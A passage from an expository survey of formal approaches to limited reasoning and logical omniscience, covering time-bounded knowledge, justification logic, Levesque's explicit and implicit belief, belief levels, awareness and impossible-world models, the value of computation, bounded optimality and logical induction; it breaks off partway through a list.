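Duc preferred to include the time in the statement about knowledge. In *On the Epistemic Foundations of Agent Theories*, he read the formula Kˣφ as "the agent knows φ within x units of time". He required the agent to be able to choose the right procedure reliably, not merely to have one. If φ is "8633 is composite" and the agent in the table with a budget of 24 makes one division per unit of time, then K²⁴φ is true and K²⁰φ is false. K⁰φ expresses explicit knowledge, since the answer is available at once. "Kˣφ for some x" expresses what the agent can establish eventually.

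Duc's basic logic includes three principles:

- If the agent knows φ within x units, it also knows φ within any longer time.
- If it can eventually establish φ and "φ implies ψ", it can eventually establish ψ.
- It can eventually establish every theorem of the logic.

None of these requires the agent to know anything at time 0, so the logic avoids omniscience and still describes a rational agent. But the last two set no limit on how long "eventually" may be, so Duc used complexity theory to set one. If answering a question of length l takes at most f(l) steps, an agent should have the answer after c × f(l) units of time, where c depends on the agent's speed.

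A robot that fills in a million rows of a truth table per second needs about a second for 20 basic statements and nearly 13 days for 40. A second robot that knows this, and knows the first must choose a route within a minute, can predict which questions the first will have settled by then. If the first robot uses a cleverer method, f gives only the worst-case time, so the second can predict when the first will certainly have an answer but can't rule out an earlier one.

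Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, credited Duc with the idea of using complexity theory but found it largely undeveloped. Duc had not specified the functions that measure difficulty, and it remained unknown whether any procedure could decide what follows in his logic.

### A test for omniscience

Artemov and Kuznets wanted a theory that could explain why adults can play noughts and crosses perfectly while nobody plays perfect chess. In both games the rules and the position determine whether a player can avoid losing, and only the amount of reasoning differs. They proposed two tests for a logic of knowledge. Both compare the length of a claim that an agent knows F with the difficulty of proving F:

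- **The weak test.** Whenever the logic makes it valid that the agent knows F, F has a proof whose length is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of that claim.
- **The strong test.** A polynomial-time algorithm can construct a proof of F from the claim.

In a standard modal logic, the claim that an agent knows F is written KF, which is one symbol longer than F and valid exactly when F is. If such a logic passed the weak test, every valid formula would have a short proof. Both "yes" and "no" answers about validity could then be checked quickly, and NP would equal co-NP. If it passed the strong test, P would equal NP. Most computer scientists believe that neither equality holds, and if they are right, standard modal logics fail both tests. Assuming that the agent knows only the axioms and must infer the rest doesn't help, because KF is still just as short.

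Artemov and Kuznets address the problem by putting more information into the claim. They first write KₙF, "the agent can learn F in n steps", and add n to the claim's length. A hard theorem then needs a long claim, and this logic passes the weak test if one measures a proof by the number of formulas in it. But the claim does not help in finding the proof.

Justification logic, which Artemov had developed earlier, replaces K with a term that records the reasoning. If t justifies "A implies B" and s justifies A, then t·s justifies B. Suppose that k and s are the names of these two axiom schemes:

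- k: A ⇒ (B ⇒ A)
- s: (A ⇒ (B ⇒ C)) ⇒ ((A ⇒ B) ⇒ (A ⇒ C))

The term (s·k)·k then justifies "p implies p". To recover the proof, one starts with this instance of s:

(p ⇒ ((p ⇒ p) ⇒ p)) ⇒ ((p ⇒ (p ⇒ p)) ⇒ (p ⇒ p))

The part before the main arrow is an instance of k, so modus ponens gives (p ⇒ (p ⇒ p)) ⇒ (p ⇒ p). The first part of this formula is also an instance of k, so applying modus ponens again gives p ⇒ p. A program can find the right instances in polynomial time, so justification logic passes the strong test. Artemov and Kuznets made the same point with famous theorems. Merely stating Fermat's Last Theorem never helped anyone know it, but the proof object that the computer program Coq produced for the Four Colour Theorem lets others check the result.

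These tests assess a logic by how its proofs grow as formulas get longer, so they cannot determine whether a particular agent knows that 8633 is composite. They also cover only knowledge of valid formulas. Artemov and Kuznets deferred the case where an agent reasons from other information, such as the robot's belief that the lift is out of order.

### Does word order matter?

In 1984 Levesque objected that sentence-based accounts of belief are too fine-grained. If an agent's beliefs are a set of sentences, it can believe "a or b" without believing "b or a" unless some rule connects the two. But someone who believes that Ann or Bob has the key already believes that Bob or Ann has it.

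A defender can easily add such a rule. Kaplan and Schubert's example machine converts each statement into clauses before comparing it with what it has stored. If a clause is an unordered set of statements, "a or b" and "b or a" become the same clause. The fine distinctions are also accurate for some programs. Prolog, for example, can find or miss an answer depending on the order of its sentences.

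However, ignoring every difference between logically equivalent sentences brings back much of logical omniscience. All valid formulas are equivalent to one another, so an agent that believed "p or not-p" would have to believe every other valid formula, including those that take exponentially long to check. A theorist has to decide which differences are only notational. The sentence-based accounts leave this decision to whoever designs the procedure, while Levesque wanted it to follow from what the sentences mean.

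### Is this just the agent's program again?

Halpern and colleagues admitted that algorithmic knowledge has no interesting properties of its own if the algorithm can be anything. Halpern and Pucella make this precise by showing that for any finite list of statements, however incoherent, some algorithm answers "Yes" to exactly the statements on the list (and several rival formalisms can describe the same agents). So if we learn that an agent knows p and "p implies q", we can infer nothing about what else it knows. To find out whether it knows q, we would have to run its algorithm, and then we might as well describe the program without mentioning knowledge.

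This criticism seems correct for an arbitrary algorithm, but it is weaker if we know something about the algorithm. For example, if the algorithm is sound, whatever the agent knows is true. In *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, Pucella went further by fixing the agent's rules of inference, and showed that one can then mechanically derive the laws governing its knowledge from those rules.

His main example is an adversary who intercepts encrypted messages, in a model that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published in 1983. The adversary has every message he receives. If he has two messages joined together, he has each of them. If he has an encrypted message and the matching decryption key, he has its contents. Suppose he intercepts three things:

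1. A secret, encrypted with key 1.
2. The decryption key for key 1, encrypted with key 2.
3. The decryption key for key 2.

The adversary uses the third to open the second, then uses the result to open the first, so he can compute the secret. Without the third he cannot open anything, however long he tries. We can show this without running any program, and it holds for every adversary who follows these rules. Pucella could also combine the two kinds of knowledge in statements such as "Alice implicitly knows that the adversary cannot compute the secret". The rules do not cover an adversary who can work out a decryption key by factoring a number that is too small, so the guarantee does not apply to him.

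## Separating what an agent believes from what its beliefs imply

In his 1984 paper *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, Levesque kept closure as a description of what an agent's beliefs imply, rather than of what it actively believes. If the delivery robot believes p and "p implies q", then q is true in every world that fits its beliefs, whether or not the robot has noticed. Levesque called q an implicit belief and accepted the possible-worlds model as the correct account of implicit belief. Explicit beliefs, which the robot actively holds to be true, needed a weaker account. According to *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015), Hintikka had suggested a similar reading of his own theory in 1962, though he did not favour it.

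Levesque thought lists of sentences too fine-grained to represent explicit belief, so he defined it by what sentences mean.

### Situations in place of worlds

Levesque replaced possible worlds with situations. A situation can support a basic statement, its negation, both or neither. It supports "A and B" if it supports both A and B, and "A or B" if it supports at least one of them. "A implies B" is short for "not-A or B".

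An agent explicitly believes whatever is supported in all the situations it considers possible. To find its implicit beliefs, one discards every situation that supports both a statement and its negation, then fills the gaps in the others in every possible way. The results are ordinary possible worlds, and the agent implicitly believes whatever is true in all of them.

Suppose the robot considers two situations possible, where p is again "the lift is out of order" and q is "parcels go by the stairs":

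| Situation | p | not-p | q | p implies q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | supported | not supported | supported | supported |
| 2 | supported | supported | not supported | supported, because not-p is |

Both situations support p and "p implies q", so the robot explicitly believes them. It doesn't explicitly believe q, because situation 2 does not support q. But no possible world fits situation 2, since p would have to be both true and false in that world. The only possible worlds left are those that fit situation 1, where q is true, so the robot implicitly believes q.

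Levesque showed that his logic can describe four kinds of agent that the standard model excludes:

- One that believes p and "p implies q" but not q.
- One that does not believe "p or not-p", because some situation leaves p undecided.
- One that believes p but not "p and (q or not-q)", although the two are logically equivalent.
- One that believes both p and not-p without believing everything.

### The logic of explicit belief

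Explicit beliefs still have some consequences that the agent cannot miss. For example, an agent that believes "p and q" also believes p. Levesque proved that believing A guarantees believing B exactly when A entails B in a part of relevance logic that Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap had developed. Relevance logicians require the premises of an inference to have something to do with its conclusion. They reject the rules that a contradiction implies everything and that every statement implies "q or not-q".

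Levesque gave a computational reason to prefer this logic. Suppose the knowledge base and the query are both lists of clauses joined by "and". Deciding whether the query follows from the knowledge base in ordinary logic is co-NP-complete. But deciding whether an agent that explicitly believes the knowledge base must also explicitly believe the query takes time proportional to m × n, where m and n are the lengths of the two lists. For each clause in the query, a program only has to look for a stored clause whose parts all appear in the query clause.

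This test is enough because the query does not follow from the knowledge base when the test fails. If no stored clause fits inside the query clause, every stored clause has at least one part missing from the query clause. If we pick one such part from each stored clause, the situation that supports exactly these parts supports the whole knowledge base but not the query. The parts we pick may include both p and not-p, because a situation can support both. In ordinary logic, the parts would have to be consistent with one another, and finding a consistent set takes a long time.

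### Too weak and too strong

Much of the criticism of this approach concerned the idea of a statement that is both true and false. Every situation that supports p and "not-p or q" supports either q or "p and not-p". So the robot can fail to believe q only if it considers it possible that the lift both is and isn't out of order. This is an odd explanation of why people miss inferences, because Cherniak's Jones, who never combines a = b with b = c, doesn't suspect that a = b is both true and false.

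Liu, Lakemeyer and Levesque, in *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information*, made a different criticism in 2004. They argued that the 1984 account makes an agent do too little reasoning in some cases and too much in others. They illustrated the second fault with a puzzle, which we can restate in terms of seven parcels, a to g. The robot has eight statements:

1. a is fragile, or e is fragile, or f is fragile.
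2. a is fragile, or e is fragile, or f is urgent.
3. a is fragile, or e is urgent, or c is fragile.
4. a is fragile, or e is urgent, or c is urgent.
5. a is urgent, or b is fragile, or d is fragile.
6. a is urgent, or b is fragile, or d is urgent.
7. a is urgent, or b is urgent, or g is fragile.
8. a is urgent, or b is urgent, or g is urgent.

The statements imply that at least one parcel is both fragile and urgent. Suppose that none is. Then statements 1 and 2 require a or e to be fragile, because f cannot be both fragile and urgent. Statements 3 and 4 similarly require a to be fragile or e to be urgent. Since e cannot be both, a must be fragile. The same reasoning about b in statements 5 to 8 shows that a must also be urgent, which contradicts the supposition. If statement 6 had "c is urgent" in place of "d is urgent", the conclusion would no longer follow.

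These statements contain no "not", and without negation explicit belief in the 1984 sense is the same as ordinary logical consequence. The robot must therefore believe the answer to this puzzle, although it may believe p and "p implies q" without believing q. Levesque's complexity theorem still holds, because it applies only when the query is a list of clauses. Rewriting "a is both, or b is both, ..., or g is both" in that form takes 2⁷ = 128 clauses, and with 40 parcels it would take more than a trillion.

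### Belief in levels

Liu and colleagues replaced explicit belief with an infinite series of belief levels, starting at 0, each allowing more reasoning than the last. At level 0, the agent believes its stored clauses and whatever it can derive from them by unit propagation. This rule lets an agent that believes p delete not-p from any clause that contains it, so the agent can derive q from p and "not-p or q" at level 0.

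At higher levels the agent can also reason by cases. It accepts a conclusion at level k if it can pick a stored clause, suppose each part of it to be true in turn, and reach the conclusion at level k − 1 in every case.

Suppose the knowledge base consists of "p or q" and "not-p or q". Neither statement alone fixes the truth of p or q, so unit propagation derives nothing and the agent does not believe q at level 0. At level 1 it can split "p or q" into cases. If p is true, unit propagation on "not-p or q" gives q. In the other case, q is already true. Since q holds in both cases, the agent believes q at level 1.

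The parcel puzzle needs level 8. Liu and colleagues had to give up the distributive law to keep the puzzle's answer out of the lower levels. An agent may believe "p and (q or r)" at some level without believing "(p and q) or (p and r)" at the same level. If an agent could always make that step, it could expand the eight statements and find the answer.

They proved that for a propositional knowledge base of size n, stored as clauses, and a query of size l, answering at level k takes on the order of (l × n)ᵏ⁺¹ steps in the worst case, which is polynomial for any fixed k. Suppose n is 1,000, l is 10, and a computer makes a million steps a second. If we ignore constant factors, a query takes at most a hundredth of a second at level 0, 100 seconds at level 1 and nearly 12 days at level 2. Although these are worst-case figures, probably only the lowest levels will be practical for large knowledge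 bases. For one class of first-order knowledge bases, they proved only that a program can always find the answer eventually.

### Removing worlds

In 2020, Lakemeyer and Levesque gave belief levels a foundation in possible worlds, and their 2026 paper restates the propositional part of that logic. In each of their worlds, a basic statement is true, false, or both. Unlike the situations in the 1984 logic, a world cannot leave a statement undecided. At level 0, the agent believes a statement when every world it considers possible supports it.

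With two basic statements there are nine worlds. The table shows what happens to them when "p or q" and "not-p or q" are all that the agent believes:

| | q true | q false | q both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **p true** | kept | excluded by "not-p or q" | kept |
| **p false** | kept | excluded by "p or q" | kept |
| **p both** | kept | kept at level 0, removed at level 1 | kept |

At level 0, seven worlds remain. In one of them p is both true and false and q is just false, so the agent does not believe q. To reach level 1, the agent removes any world where a definite claim depends on giving some statement the value "both". The claim that q is not true holds only in this world, so it depends entirely on treating p as both true and false, and the agent removes the world. The other six all support q, so the agent believes q at level 1.

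The removal has the same effect as one step of resolution, which combines "p or q" with "not-p or q" to get the clause q. Of the seven worlds, only the one the agent removed does not support q. Lakemeyer and Levesque proved that, in general, removing worlds k times leaves exactly the worlds that support every clause produced by k rounds of resolution, where one round combines every pair of clauses that can be combined.

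### What the levels guarantee

If the knowledge base is all that the agent believes, the 2020 logic guarantees the following:

- The agent believes every stored statement at level 0.
- Whatever it believes at one level, it also believes at every higher level.
- Its beliefs are sound, so everything it believes at any level follows from the knowledge base.
- They are eventually complete, so everything that follows from the knowledge base appears at some level.
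- At any fixed level, computing whether the agent believes a given statement takes polynomial time in the size of the knowledge base.

The restriction to "all that the agent believes" matters for claims about ignorance. If we know only that the agent believes p, we can't conclude that it doesn't believe q, because it may have other beliefs.

The guarantee of polynomial time also requires the query and each stored statement to be small, however many statements there are, because the program first rewrites them as clauses, and a long statement can produce exponentially many. The level must also stay fixed, because the number of clauses can grow rapidly with each round of combining them. If a program starts with 1,000 clauses and gets at most one useful new clause from each pair, it could have about half a million after one round and 125 billion after two. If a single level included every consequence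 of every knowledge base, a program could decide them all in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P equals NP.

This logic also keeps part of logical omniscience. Every three-valued world supports every valid propositional formula, so the agent believes all such formulas at level 0. The 1984 agent, by contrast, could fail to believe "p or not-p" because a situation could leave p undecided. Requiring queries to be small keeps this from making the computation intractable, but it does not make the agent more realistic.

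### Looking inward without looking ahead

The 2026 paper adds beliefs about beliefs. An agent can now believe at level 1 that parcels go by the stairs and that it did not believe this at level 0. Lakemeyer and Levesque show that at every level the agent recognises what it believes and does not believe at that level. The standard model also requires this kind of introspection, but Church's theorem makes it impossible for an agent that reasons in first-order logic. At a fixed level of the propositional logic, the computation always ends, so the agent can recognise its ignorance.

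It cannot see what more effort would reveal. With "p or q" and "not-p or q" as its knowledge base, the agent's beliefs about q are these:

| Statement about the agent's own beliefs | Does the agent believe it at level 0? | Does the agent believe it at level 1? |
|---|---|---|
| "I do not believe q at level 0" | Yes | Yes |
| "I believe q at level 1" | No | Yes |
| "I do not believe q at level 1" | No | No |

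An agent at level 0 can't find out what it would believe at level 1 without doing the work of level 1. It can assume only that more reasoning would remove anywhere from none to all of its present worlds. An earlier version, from 2013, let an agent know at level 0 whether it could establish a statement at level 8, which Lakemeyer and Levesque now consider "much too strong".

But in the new version, the agent at level 0 does not even believe "either I believe q at level 1 or I do not", although this has the form of a valid formula. It also never rules out that more effort will lead it to believe a contradiction.

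One could try to remove this second result by telling the agent that its knowledge base is consistent. Lakemeyer and Levesque prove that this would bring back full logical reasoning at level 0. The agent would still not believe q at level 0, but it would believe at level 0 that it will not believe not-q at level 1. It could form such a belief about any consequence of its knowledge base, and about nothing else. It could therefore find out whether a statement follows by asking itself whether it could come to believe the negation. Answering that question must then be as hard as deciding consequence, so the agent's reasoning would no longer be tractable.

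### Awareness and impossible worlds

In 1988, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a simpler way to restrict belief. They kept the ordinary possible worlds and added a list of formulas the agent is aware of. The agent knows a formula if it is on the list and true in every world the agent considers possible. If q is not on the list, the agent can know p and "p implies q" without knowing q.

The list can be arbitrary, but economists usually generate it from basic statements. A robot that has never heard of the outside ramp is then unaware of every formula that mentions the ramp, and aware of all the others. This is a natural way to represent a missing concept, but not limited reasoning, because the robot still knows every consequence it can state in its own vocabulary.

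Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, starts from the agent's stored sentences instead. An agent explicitly believes exactly the sentences in its belief base, and the worlds it considers possible are those in which all these sentences are true. He objects that the usual models take the set of worlds as given, with no account of where it comes from. Suppose all the robots in a building take it for granted that parcels go by the stairs when the lift is out of order. Robot 1 has stored that the lift is out of order and that robot 2 explicitly believes this too. Robot 1 then implicitly believes that robot 2 implicitly believes that parcels go by the stairs, though neither robot has stored anything about stairs. Lorini shows how to translate his logic into Fagin and Halpern's.

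Other theorists add impossible worlds, in which the laws of logic can fail. A modeller can list the formulas that are true in such a world. The list might include p and "p implies q" but not q, so an agent that considers this world possible does not know q. Levesque's situations are a restricted kind of impossible world, in which "and" and "or" still follow their usual rules.

### When the approaches can describe the same agents

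Halpern and Pucella compare awareness and impossible worlds with algorithmic knowledge and with listing the sentences an agent knows. In the basic setting, all four approaches can describe an agent that knows exactly the statements on any finite list, even if the list contains both p and not-p.

The construction for awareness uses an agent that considers no worlds possible. Every formula is then trivially true in every world the agent considers possible, so the awareness list alone determines what the agent knows. The construction for impossible worlds uses an agent that considers a single world possible, in which exactly the listed statements are true.

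Neither method works if the agent must consider at least one ordinary world possible. Everything it knows must then be true in that world, so it can't know both p and not-p. Under the same requirement, an agent described with impossible worlds must know p if it knows that it knows p, but an agent described with awareness need not, because its awareness can differ from one world to another. The requirement doesn't affect a description that uses a list of known sentences or an algorithm, since neither depends on worlds.

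The approaches differ further when beliefs have probabilities, because a modeller needs worlds to assign those probabilities to. Suppose an agent is asked whether 8633 is composite and gives up before it reaches the factor 89. It might reasonably assign probability 0.7 to the number being composite. In every ordinary world 8633 = 89 × 97, so an awareness model gives the statement probability 1 regardless of what is on the agent's list. With impossible worlds, the modeller can assign 0.7 to worlds where the number is composite and 0.3 to impossible worlds where it is prime.

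Impossible worlds also allow much stranger opinions. If the modeller assigns 0.5 to "composite", 0.3 to "prime" and 0.2 to a world where neither statement is true, the two probabilities add up to only 0.8. If both statements are true in some world, the total can be more than 1. Halpern and Pucella prove that hardly any law of probability still holds, apart from the requirement that each probability is between 0 and 1. Because the approach can describe almost any confused agent, it predicts very little unless the modeller has a principled way of choosing the worlds.

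### Choosing an approach

Halpern and Pucella advise modellers to choose according to why the agent misses a consequence:

| Why the agent misses it | What they suggest | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks a concept | Awareness generated from basic statements | A planner never thinks of one possible outcome of an attack |
| It lacks computing power, and the modeller knows its algorithm | Algorithmic knowledge | An adversary decrypts messages by fixed rules |
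| It lacks computing power, and its algorithm is unknown or unimportant | Awareness or a list of known sentences | Alice estimates whether Eve has decrypted a message |
| It has a mistaken picture of what is possible | Impossible worlds | Alice does not know whether a large number is prime |

They base this on examples and call the discussion somewhat informal, but the distinction they draw in the last case is useful. An awareness model describes Alice from outside. A modeller who knows that the number is prime can use a single world where it is prime and leave that fact off Alice's list. A model with two worlds, one of them impossible, represents Alice's own view, in which the number may or may not be prime.

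It is hard to decide which impossible worlds to include. If Alice understands multiplication, she can't clearly imagine a world where 89 × 97 isn't 8633. Halpern and Pucella suggest that people never specify worlds in such detail. Alice might care about ten numbers and consider the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label them "prime" or "composite", without working out how multiplication would work in each. Only one combination is possible. A quick test removes the obviously impossible ones, such as any in which 3 is composite, and more computation removes others.

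The same method applies to a set of rules that nobody has checked for conflicts. In one example, one rule permits female students to play sports and another forbids female faculty members from playing. A user who applies the rules case by case will treat as possible a world where a woman is both a student and a faculty member, and so is both permitted and forbidden to play. The user has no reason to notice that this world is impossible until someone asks about such a person.

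### Do the levels describe any real reasoner?

Belief levels are less arbitrary than a list of known sentences, but one can object that nobody reasons by removing three-valued worlds, and that a level need not correspond to any natural amount of effort. A comparison of the two logics supports this objection. The table gives the lowest level at which the agent reaches each conclusion:

| Conclusion | 2004 logic (case splits) | 2020 logic (rounds of resolution) |
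|---|---|---|
| q, from p and "p implies q" | 0 | 1 |
| The end of a chain of a million conditionals, from its beginning | 0 | 20 |
| q, from "p or q" and "not-p or q" | 1 | 1 |
| Some parcel is both fragile and urgent | 8 | 0 |

The chain takes 20 rounds because each round of resolution can at most double the length of the pieces the agent has joined, and 2²⁰ is just over a million. The parcel puzzle is at level 0 in the 2020 logic because the program rewrites the question as 128 clauses before it counts any effort, and each of the 128 contains one of the eight stored statements. A person would surely find the puzzle harder than a single use of "p implies q", so the 2020 logic ranks these two in the wrong order. The 2004 logic gets that order right but treats a million inferences as no effort.

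Klassen and colleagues accept part of the objection. An earlier logic of this family assumes that knowledge is basically a set of clauses, and they found no philosophical or psychological motivation for that assumption. In that logic, an agent can't believe "either p and q are both true, or r and s are both true" at level 0 unless it already believes one of the two alternatives. Their own logic avoids this result by using partial descriptions of the world, but it still measures effort in nested case splits. They say researchers still need to compare their logic with how people perform.

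Their main defence is that the levels specify a reasoning service that an agent can use, not the mechanism of a mind. The robot sends a question and a level, and the service answers "yes" if the conclusion is available at that level and "no" otherwise. This seems to me a good answer for someone building a robot. Even if the numbering is artificial, the stored statements and the definition of the level determine every answer, so the service avoids Levesque and Brachman's complaint about time limits. The defence does not help someone who wants to know what a chess player or an existing program believes, because nothing shows that either stops at a particular level.

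There is better evidence that a theory of belief needs some measure of effort than there is for any particular measure. A man who is sure that he has no older brother may reason that if he had one, he would know. Klassen and colleagues suggest he means that it would be obvious to him, since he hasn't checked all the consequences of his beliefs. They also describe an instructor who truthfully tells her students that an exam covers only the first five chapters and that she expects it to be easy. Knowing that she expects it to be easy, the students can give up on an approach that becomes complicated. Standard logics of knowledge cannot easily explain how this helps, because they treat the students as logically omniscient, and a logically omniscient student would find every exam equally easy.

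None of these logics determines which level an agent should use. Klassen and colleagues assume that the agent has some other mechanism for deciding how much effort a question deserves.

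## Computation as a decision made under uncertainty

The logics of limited belief don't specify how much effort an agent should put into a question. Decision theorists address this by treating thinking as an action. It takes time or money, and the agent can't be sure in advance that it will help. They treat the agent as uncertain about any consequence of its beliefs that it hasn't yet worked out, much as it is uncertain about tomorrow's weather. The agent should work out the consequence only if the expected benefit outweighs the time or money required.

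### When a calculation is worth doing

Suppose an agent must choose between two options. Option A is worth 10. Option B is worth either 4 or 14, with equal probability, and the agent can calculate which.

If the agent chooses at once, it should take A, which is worth 10, because B is worth only 9 on average. If it calculates first, half the time it finds that B is worth 14 and takes B, and half the time it finds that B is worth 4 and takes A. Its average result is then (14 + 10) / 2 = 12. The calculation raises the expected value from 10 to 12, so it is worthwhile only if the resources it uses are worth less than 2.

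The value of a computation is, in general:

(expected value of the best choice after the computation) − (expected value of the best choice now) − (cost of the computation)

A computation that cannot change the choice is worthless. If B were worth either 4 or 9, the agent would take A in both cases and should not do the calculation. An unreliable calculation can still be worth something. If its answer is right 80 per cent of the time, B is worth 12 on average after a favourable answer and 6 after an unfavourable one. The agent would take B after the first and A after the second, so it can expect (12 + 10) / 2 = 11. The calculation is then worth 1, before subtracting the resources it uses. At 60 per cent it is worth nothing, because even after a favourable answer B is worth only 10 on average, the same as A.

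The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should aim for "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", as Russell and Subramanian (1995) recall in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist and physician, developed the idea in the late 1980s as the expected value of computation. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* describes how his project Protos used it in medical decisions, where a program had to choose whether to refine its analysis or act immediately. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied similar calculations to search in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*.

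This approach explains why the shopkeeper uses a calculator, which Newell's knowledge level could not explain. She is uncertain about the total, and a wrong guess would probably be worse for her than spending a few seconds typing.

However, judging computations one at a time can mislead. Suppose the agent can run the calculation that is right 60 per cent of the time twice, with independent errors. Both answers will be favourable 26 per cent of the time, and B is then worth about 10.92 on average. The two runs together are worth 0.24, but the first is worth nothing by itself, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would never start. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) presents a method that uses this one-step value as a lower limit and the value of perfect information as an upper limit (0 and 2 in our example). The method learns from experience where between these limits to place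 its estimate of a computation's value.

### Deciding how long to think

The agent had to do some arithmetic to find that the calculation was worth 2. That arithmetic also took time, so perhaps the agent should first have worked out whether the arithmetic was worth doing, and so on without end. Simon avoided this regress by having agents accept the first satisfactory option.

In practice, roughly estimating a computation's value can take far less computing than carrying it out. Chess programs that limit how far they look ahead depend on this. But choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original problem, and Russell and Subramanian saw no reason to suppose that the usual approximations were optimal in any sense.

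They proposed judging programs instead of individual actions or individual bouts of thinking. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well, on average, as any other program that the same machine could run in the same environment. In symbols, the best program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over every program l that machine M can run,

where V(l, M, E) is the expected value of what happens when M runs l in the environments E. The time a program spends thinking counts against it automatically, because the world carries on while it thinks.

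Such a program must exist for any machine with finite memory. A computer with 8 megabytes can hold 2⁶⁷˒¹⁰⁸˒⁸⁶⁴ different programs. Some of them play legal chess, and at least one of those would score best against a given group of grandmasters under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian contrasted this best-scoring program with one that always finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They thought the definition of rationality that AI got from McCarthy and Newell encouraged researchers to build the second kind of program and then try to speed it up.

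Their main illustration is a machine that reads addresses on letters and must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. A small example shows how they compare programs. The machine has three procedures for choosing an action:

- Procedure 1 takes 2 seconds and earns 0.2.
- Procedure 2 takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5.
- Procedure 3 takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7.

The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. When it arrives, the machine uses the best result it has so far, and earns nothing if it has none. The expected reward of each program is then easy to calculate:

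| Program | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Procedure 1 only | 0.16 |
| Procedure 2 only | 0.25 |
| Procedure 3 only | 0.21 |
| Procedure 1, then 2 | 0.25 |
| Procedure 1, then 3 | 0.21 |

If the machine runs procedure 1 and then procedure 2, it has the first result from 2 to 7 seconds and the second from 7 to 10, for a score of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. No program does better, so both programs that score 0.25 are bounded-optimal. On a machine twice as fast, procedure 3 alone would score 0.455 and be among the best programs, while procedure 2 alone would score 0.375.

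A machine with one of these programs runs its procedures in a fixed order until the deadline, so it never has to decide how long to think, and the regress does not begin. But the designer still has to find the program. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) objected that this moves the problem from the agent to its design, and that boundedly optimal agents are generally hard to design.

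Both points seem right. The machine and its environment determine which program is best, whether or not anyone has calculated it. A designer could also find a good program by trial and error. Unlike perfect rationality, bounded optimality therefore sets a standard that some program can meet, but it gives little help in finding that program.

### Allowing for a faster machine

Computer scientists usually ask only whether a program is the fastest possible up to a constant factor, so that slightly quicker instructions make no difference. Russell and Subramanian relaxed bounded optimality in the same way. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some constant k such that, on a machine k times faster, it does at least as well as any rival does on the original machine. They compare worst-case performance, and only in environments above some level of complexity.

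The reason for speeding up the machine instead of giving the program more time is that a letter sorter with twice as long to think would also miss more deadlines.

With this relaxation, a designer can build one program for many kinds of time pressure. The designer finds the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then for 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and combines them to run one after another. None of the three procedures above finishes within 1 second, procedure 1 is best for 2 and 4 seconds, and procedure 3 is best for 8. The combined program therefore runs procedure 1 twice and then procedure 3.

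On a machine four times faster, the combined program produces its first result after 0.5 seconds and the result of procedure 3 after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, running procedure 1 and then procedure 2 produces results after 2 and 7 seconds. The combined program's result is never worse than the other program's, so it does at least as well whatever the deadline.

The factor of four comes from doubling the deadlines. All the earlier attempts together take less time than the current one, which accounts for a factor of two. The real deadline may fall just before the current attempt would have finished, which accounts for the other factor of two. If there is no deadline but the value of a result falls steadily with time, the program also needs a threshold for when a result is good enough to stop.

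Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the constant k. A k of four is tolerable for a letter sorter whose owner can buy a faster computer. But the definition also allows a k of a billion, and Russell and Subramanian acknowledged that a result with an enormous k would be unsatisfactory.

### Why probability theory makes every theorem certain

The agent with options A and B assigned equal probabilities to the possible results of its calculation, even though the result already follows from the facts and the rules of arithmetic. Good called probabilities that change through thinking alone "dynamic". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes Russell and Wefald's point that such probabilities cannot obey the standard laws of probability.

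One of these laws requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Every theorem of arithmetic follows from the axioms alone, so any statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. An agent that obeys the laws must be as sure of this claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2 if the claim is true, and must give it probability 0 if it is false. The laws therefore rule out a probability of one tenth, which seems sensible for someone who has not computed the digit.

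Defining probability over possible worlds gives the same result, because a theorem is true in all of them and so has probability 1. Probability theory thus assumes logical omniscience. It was designed for uncertainty about facts that thinking alone cannot settle, such as whether an unseen coin came up heads.

Philosophers have often defended the laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose, called a Dutch book. Suppose an agent will pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd, and the digit is in fact even. It is even in every possible world, so the agent is certain to lose 50 cents. But the bookmaker needs to know the digit to exploit this. If every such loss counts as irrational, an agent must know all of mathematics to be rational.

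### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues kept the betting argument but limited the bookmakers. They represented an agent's probabilities as market prices. If the agent prices a statement at 30 cents, it will buy or sell at that price a share that is worth a dollar if the statement is true. Each day the agent publishes new prices, and a slow theorem prover adds to its list of proved statements.

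Traders see the day's prices and decide what to buy and sell. An efficient trader can compute its strategy for day n in a number of steps at most polynomial in n. Some of its shares may concern unsettled statements, so the researchers value its holdings in every world that the proofs to date have not ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these values have a lower limit but no upper limit over time. Roughly, it can gain any amount while risking only a fixed sum.

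Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover reaches the statement on day 10, the trader could have lost at most $4.50 by then, the price of nine shares. By day 1,000, the trader has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000. It exploits the market because its possible losses are bounded and its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day.

An agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can satisfy this condition. Their construction has three parts:

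1. The program lists all efficient traders and gives each one a set of budgets. It scales down any trade that could take a trader over its budget.
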